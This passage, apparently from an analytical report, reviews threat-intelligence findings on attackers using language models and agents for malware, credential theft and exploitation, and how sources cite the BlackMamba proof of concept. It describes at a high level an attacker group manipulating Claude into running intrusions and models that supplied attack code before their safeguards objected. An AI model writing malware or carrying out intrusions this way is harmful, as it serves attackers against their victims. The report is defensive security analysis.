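Open models are the hardest to shut down, because no single company controls the copies people have downloaded. PROMPTSTEAL's developers got only part of this benefit, because they used a model hosted on Hugging Face, which can revoke their token. PromptLock runs OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b locally, so it needs no key.

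Running a local model on a victim's computer is difficult, and downloading one would be conspicuous. An attacker could instead have the malware query a model on a rented machine, but that would give defenders another server to find and block.

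## What have attackers mostly used AI for, and how is BlackMamba cited?

Most recorded use of AI by attackers is for preparing attacks, for example getting a model's help with writing malware. Attackers also direct AI agents, which are models that run tools and act on the results, to break into computers from the attacker's side. Security companies began to report agents more often in 2026. Malware that queries a model at run time, as BlackMamba did, has stayed rare.

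### Faster work, few new abilities

In January 2025, Google published a study of how government-backed hackers were using Gemini. Google found that the model made them more productive without giving them new capabilities (Lazzaro, 2025, *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks*). Chinese groups used Gemini to research targets, fix code and learn how to get deeper into networks, according to TechTarget. Google saw little use by Russian groups, and most of it was for coding help. The study covered only Gemini, so it couldn't show what the same hackers were doing with other companies' models.

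By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group thought attackers had moved beyond using AI only for productivity, citing malware such as PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. But most cases in the same report involved ordinary assistance, and Google described several of them as productivity gains rather than new capabilities. One Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that still contained the address of its command-and-control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

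That month Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a more ambitious use of AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group that manipulated Claude into carrying out intrusions "with minimal human oversight". Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen an underground tool that advertised autonomous agents, but no evidence of anyone using such abilities in real attacks. Both accounts can be true, because each company can best see how its own models are used.

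Google's February 2026 report also found no breakthrough that would fundamentally change the threat, either from state-backed groups or from criminals developing AI tools. A typical case was COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange to steal logins. Its makers probably built it faster with Lovable AI, a commercial service that generates websites from descriptions.

The May 2026 report contains a stronger candidate for a new capability. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to use a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed they had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool but still required a valid login. Google's discovery may have prevented the exploit from being used.

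Google inferred the AI's role largely from the script, which had a textbook style and contained an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google had high confidence in both conclusions and argued that language models are good at noticing this type of flaw, a mistaken assumption in the program's logic.

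The same report covers CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which hackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Both programs hide their malicious code among harmless code that a model wrote. In CANFAIL, the model's comments label the blocks that do nothing. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving status in 32 places just to look like an ordinary administrative script.

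Like BlackMamba, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM were designed to make malicious code harder to recognise, but their developers used the model before deploying the malware. The finished malware therefore needs no API key, and no AI provider can disable it. However, copies of the same build contain the same code, so a static signature taken from one can match the others. The advantages probably outweigh this drawback for a state-backed group that can produce a new build when it needs one.

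Even in May 2026, Google found that attackers most often used language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

### Agents that run the intrusion

Google Threat Intelligence Group published *From Prompting to Autonomy* in September 2026. In the report's main case, according to CyberInsider, a financially motivated attacker used several cooperating agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. The attacker ran the agents from an organisation's compromised cloud account. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems, handled errors and changed network addresses without constant human direction. The operation compromised thousands of third-party credentials.

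Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, covered the same report. "Reach" in the title is fair if it means scale. The techniques in the credential theft were old, and Google's researchers thought the important part was how quickly and independently the agents combined them. The researchers had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous process to find zero-days and exploit them against real targets.

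At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave advice on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks, which automate penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold", and said in an accompanying statement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

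Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The system analyses software updates to identify the flaws they fix, then creates attacks on computers that haven't installed them. It can attempt those attacks without a person directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Google linked another framework, CAIRN, to intrusion activity against targets that included the US aerospace sector, and saw a tool based on a third, PentAGI, scanning organisations across Asia.

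exploit_agent attacks flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, so it is not the autonomous zero-day discovery that Google had found no sign of in September. Some of the AI-generated exploits also failed. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that attackers mostly "aren’t using new groundbreaking methods to break into systems" and were going after known, unfixed problems with more speed and scale. This is close to the finding of January 2025, except that an agent now does much of the work itself.

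### Evidence from attackers' accounts and logs

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), whose chapter on hacking is titled "From assistant to orchestrator", covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warned that they were not typical, so the report is better evidence of what attackers can do with Claude than of what they usually do.

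An earlier Anthropic study is a better guide to how attackers usually use AI. It covered 832 accounts the company banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use was making attack tools, such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts did.

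AI coding tools keep logs of their users' prompts, and attackers sometimes leave these where researchers can find them. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of a collection of such logs and related files. It sorted the activity into writing malware, scaling up criminal operations and searching for vulnerabilities, though some of the vulnerability research looked legitimate. None of the cases involved malware that queried a model from a victim's machine.

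Talos found that the models' safeguards gave little protection. One person who knew little about programming had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic, and already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to object only after it had supplied the basic functions. Another operator, probably French-speaking, used AI to build a system that steals passwords and keys from vulnerable web servers. The system had a list of 9,180 hosts to attack, and the names of the collected files suggest that it got data from 54 targets.

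Other attempts went badly. In one, a model tried about 1.9 million passwords against a website and never logged in. In another, an operator had AI build and run a bulk email platform, and the model spent much of its time fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused. BlackMamba's generated code often failed too, but these operators could describe the problem to the model and have it try to fix it.

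The sources disagree on how much an attacker's skill still matters. Talos concluded that skill largely determines what an attacker can achieve with AI. CyberScoop, reporting on Anthropic's September publication, wrote that AI had removed the skill advantage that once separated state-sponsored hackers from lone criminals. Anthropic's study of the banned accounts suggests a way to reconcile the two. It found that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, or how well they get AI to coordinate an operation, and no longer in technical skill. The password harvester Talos described fits this finding, because Talos rated its operator as better at running intrusions than at writing software. But Talos's evidence comes from people careless enough to leave their logs behind, so it may rarely include the most skilled groups.

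### Which of these uses BlackMamba foresaw

With BlackMamba, Sims anticipated malware that queries a model at run time, the least common of the three uses. People were already debating the use of AI to help write malware when he published it, as Hutchins's article from the month before shows.

BlackMamba did not predict agents that run an intrusion from outside the victim's computer. EyeSpy came a little closer, since its model chose targets from a list and used error messages to correct code, much as the agents in the credential-theft operation dealt with their own errors. But both of Sims's programs put the loader, including the means of querying the model, on the victim's computer.

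An attacker who keeps the agent elsewhere avoids several weaknesses of that design. Defenders who capture the malware won't find the API key or the prompts in it, and the attacker can change the instructions at any time. But the attacker needs a machine to run the agent on, which is the sort of infrastructure Sims had tried to remove, and that machine can reveal the attacker. Google found exploit_agent and another agentic system, Recon, on exposed servers. Recon's dashboard could organise more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

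### How others cite BlackMamba

The white paper shows that a program can get a working keylogger from a hosted model at run time, and that one unnamed EDR product raised no alert about it. Citations that claim no more than this are accurate. Goldman, for example, calls BlackMamba a proof of concept, quotes Sims on how it works and predicts only that it "will likely heighten concerns" about criminals using AI tools.

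The academic survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) is partly accurate. It calls BlackMamba a proof of concept, describes the mechanism correctly and applies "truly polymorphic" only to the malicious component, in wording close to HYAS's own. But it describes the program as "effectively evading traditional endpoint detection and response (EDR) systems". The white paper reports a test against only one product, and nothing in it supports this general claim.

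The order of the survey's entries may also mislead readers. The entry on BlackMamba directly follows one on XXX GPT, a malicious chatbot that researchers had found on hacker forums. Anyone skimming the list could take BlackMamba for another criminal product, though they would learn otherwise from reading the entry.

Journalists overstated the test in much the same way. Dark Reading wrote that BlackMamba demonstrated "the potential for creating undetectable malware". When EyeSpy came out five months later, VPNOverview mentioned as background that BlackMamba could "evade modern security systems", without saying that this claim was based on a test against a single product. *The Evolution of Keylogger Technologies*, a 2023 survey, lists Dark Reading's article in its references. This puts the headline's phrase "Evades Modern EDR Security" in front of academic readers, though listing an article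 doesn't mean endorsing its headline.

HYAS's own blog post had encouraged such claims, and other sites republished it. CISO2CISO copied its version, *BlackMamba*, from Security Boulevard, another security site. A writer who relied on either would have repeated the exaggeration even if they read the post correctly.

Field Effect, by contrast, cites BlackMamba as an example of hype. Its co-founder wrote the response after Dark Reading's article had appeared in a LinkedIn feed "about three times too many". Field Effect's complaint that the techniques were old is fair for keylogging and running code in memory, but less fair for querying a language model at run time.

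Some sources wrongly treat BlackMamba as malware used in real attacks. The clearest example is Cross's April 2023 article, which reported that the keylogger was spreading through email scams.

Google's main reports on run-time queries (the November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 editions) don't mention BlackMamba, and neither does Talos's study of prompt logs. The omission matters most in the November 2025 edition, in which Google Threat Intelligence Group announced the "first use" of AI that writes code for malware while it runs. Google meant the first malware families of this kind that it had identified itself. Someone who saw only the heading could conclude that nobody had done it before 2025, although CyberArk and Sims had both demonstrated it in early 2023. Google's list did include one proof of concept, PromptLock, but it was limited to malware that Google had detected in 2025.

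### Sims's later account

Sims, by then a senior staff data scientist, returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Apex Adversary*, a talk at the SecTor security conference in Toronto. Sims told the audience that the "first wave of AI-driven malware is here".

One of the slides groups BlackMamba, EyeSpy and LameHug as programs that send a built-in prompt to a model and execute the reply. That description is accurate and also fits HONESTCUE, but it omits how much less the model contributes to LameHug than to BlackMamba. The word "wave" was also too strong for 2025, given how few such programs Fetterman could find a year later.

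Most of the talk concerns what Sims expected next. The "apex adversary" of the title is an orchestrator that combines several agentic abilities into what Sims calls an AI cyber combatant. It gathers information about the outside world, reasons about broad objectives and has other models write the code. Code generation, BlackMamba's whole purpose, is just one of several components. Sims's timeline ends in 2027 with this combatant.

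Sims had built parts of it as research projects. In Project Obsidian, AI agents propose attack methods and simulate their effects, then score them for plausibility, novelty and likelihood of detection. Three rounds took about 40 minutes. The best idea was meant to go to coding agents, but Sims describes copying the output into language models by hand.

Sims then tested one of the agents' ideas, an evasion technique, against Microsoft's EDR product by running a well-known chain of attack steps with and without it. HYAS never reported this kind of comparison for BlackMamba.

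Google's reports from late 2026 support the orchestration part of this forecast, since attackers now use agents to coordinate scanning, exploitation and theft. The reports offer less support for Sims's expectation that agents would come up with "truly emergent ideas", including combinations of techniques that nobody had documented. The agents Google has described mostly exploit known flaws faster.
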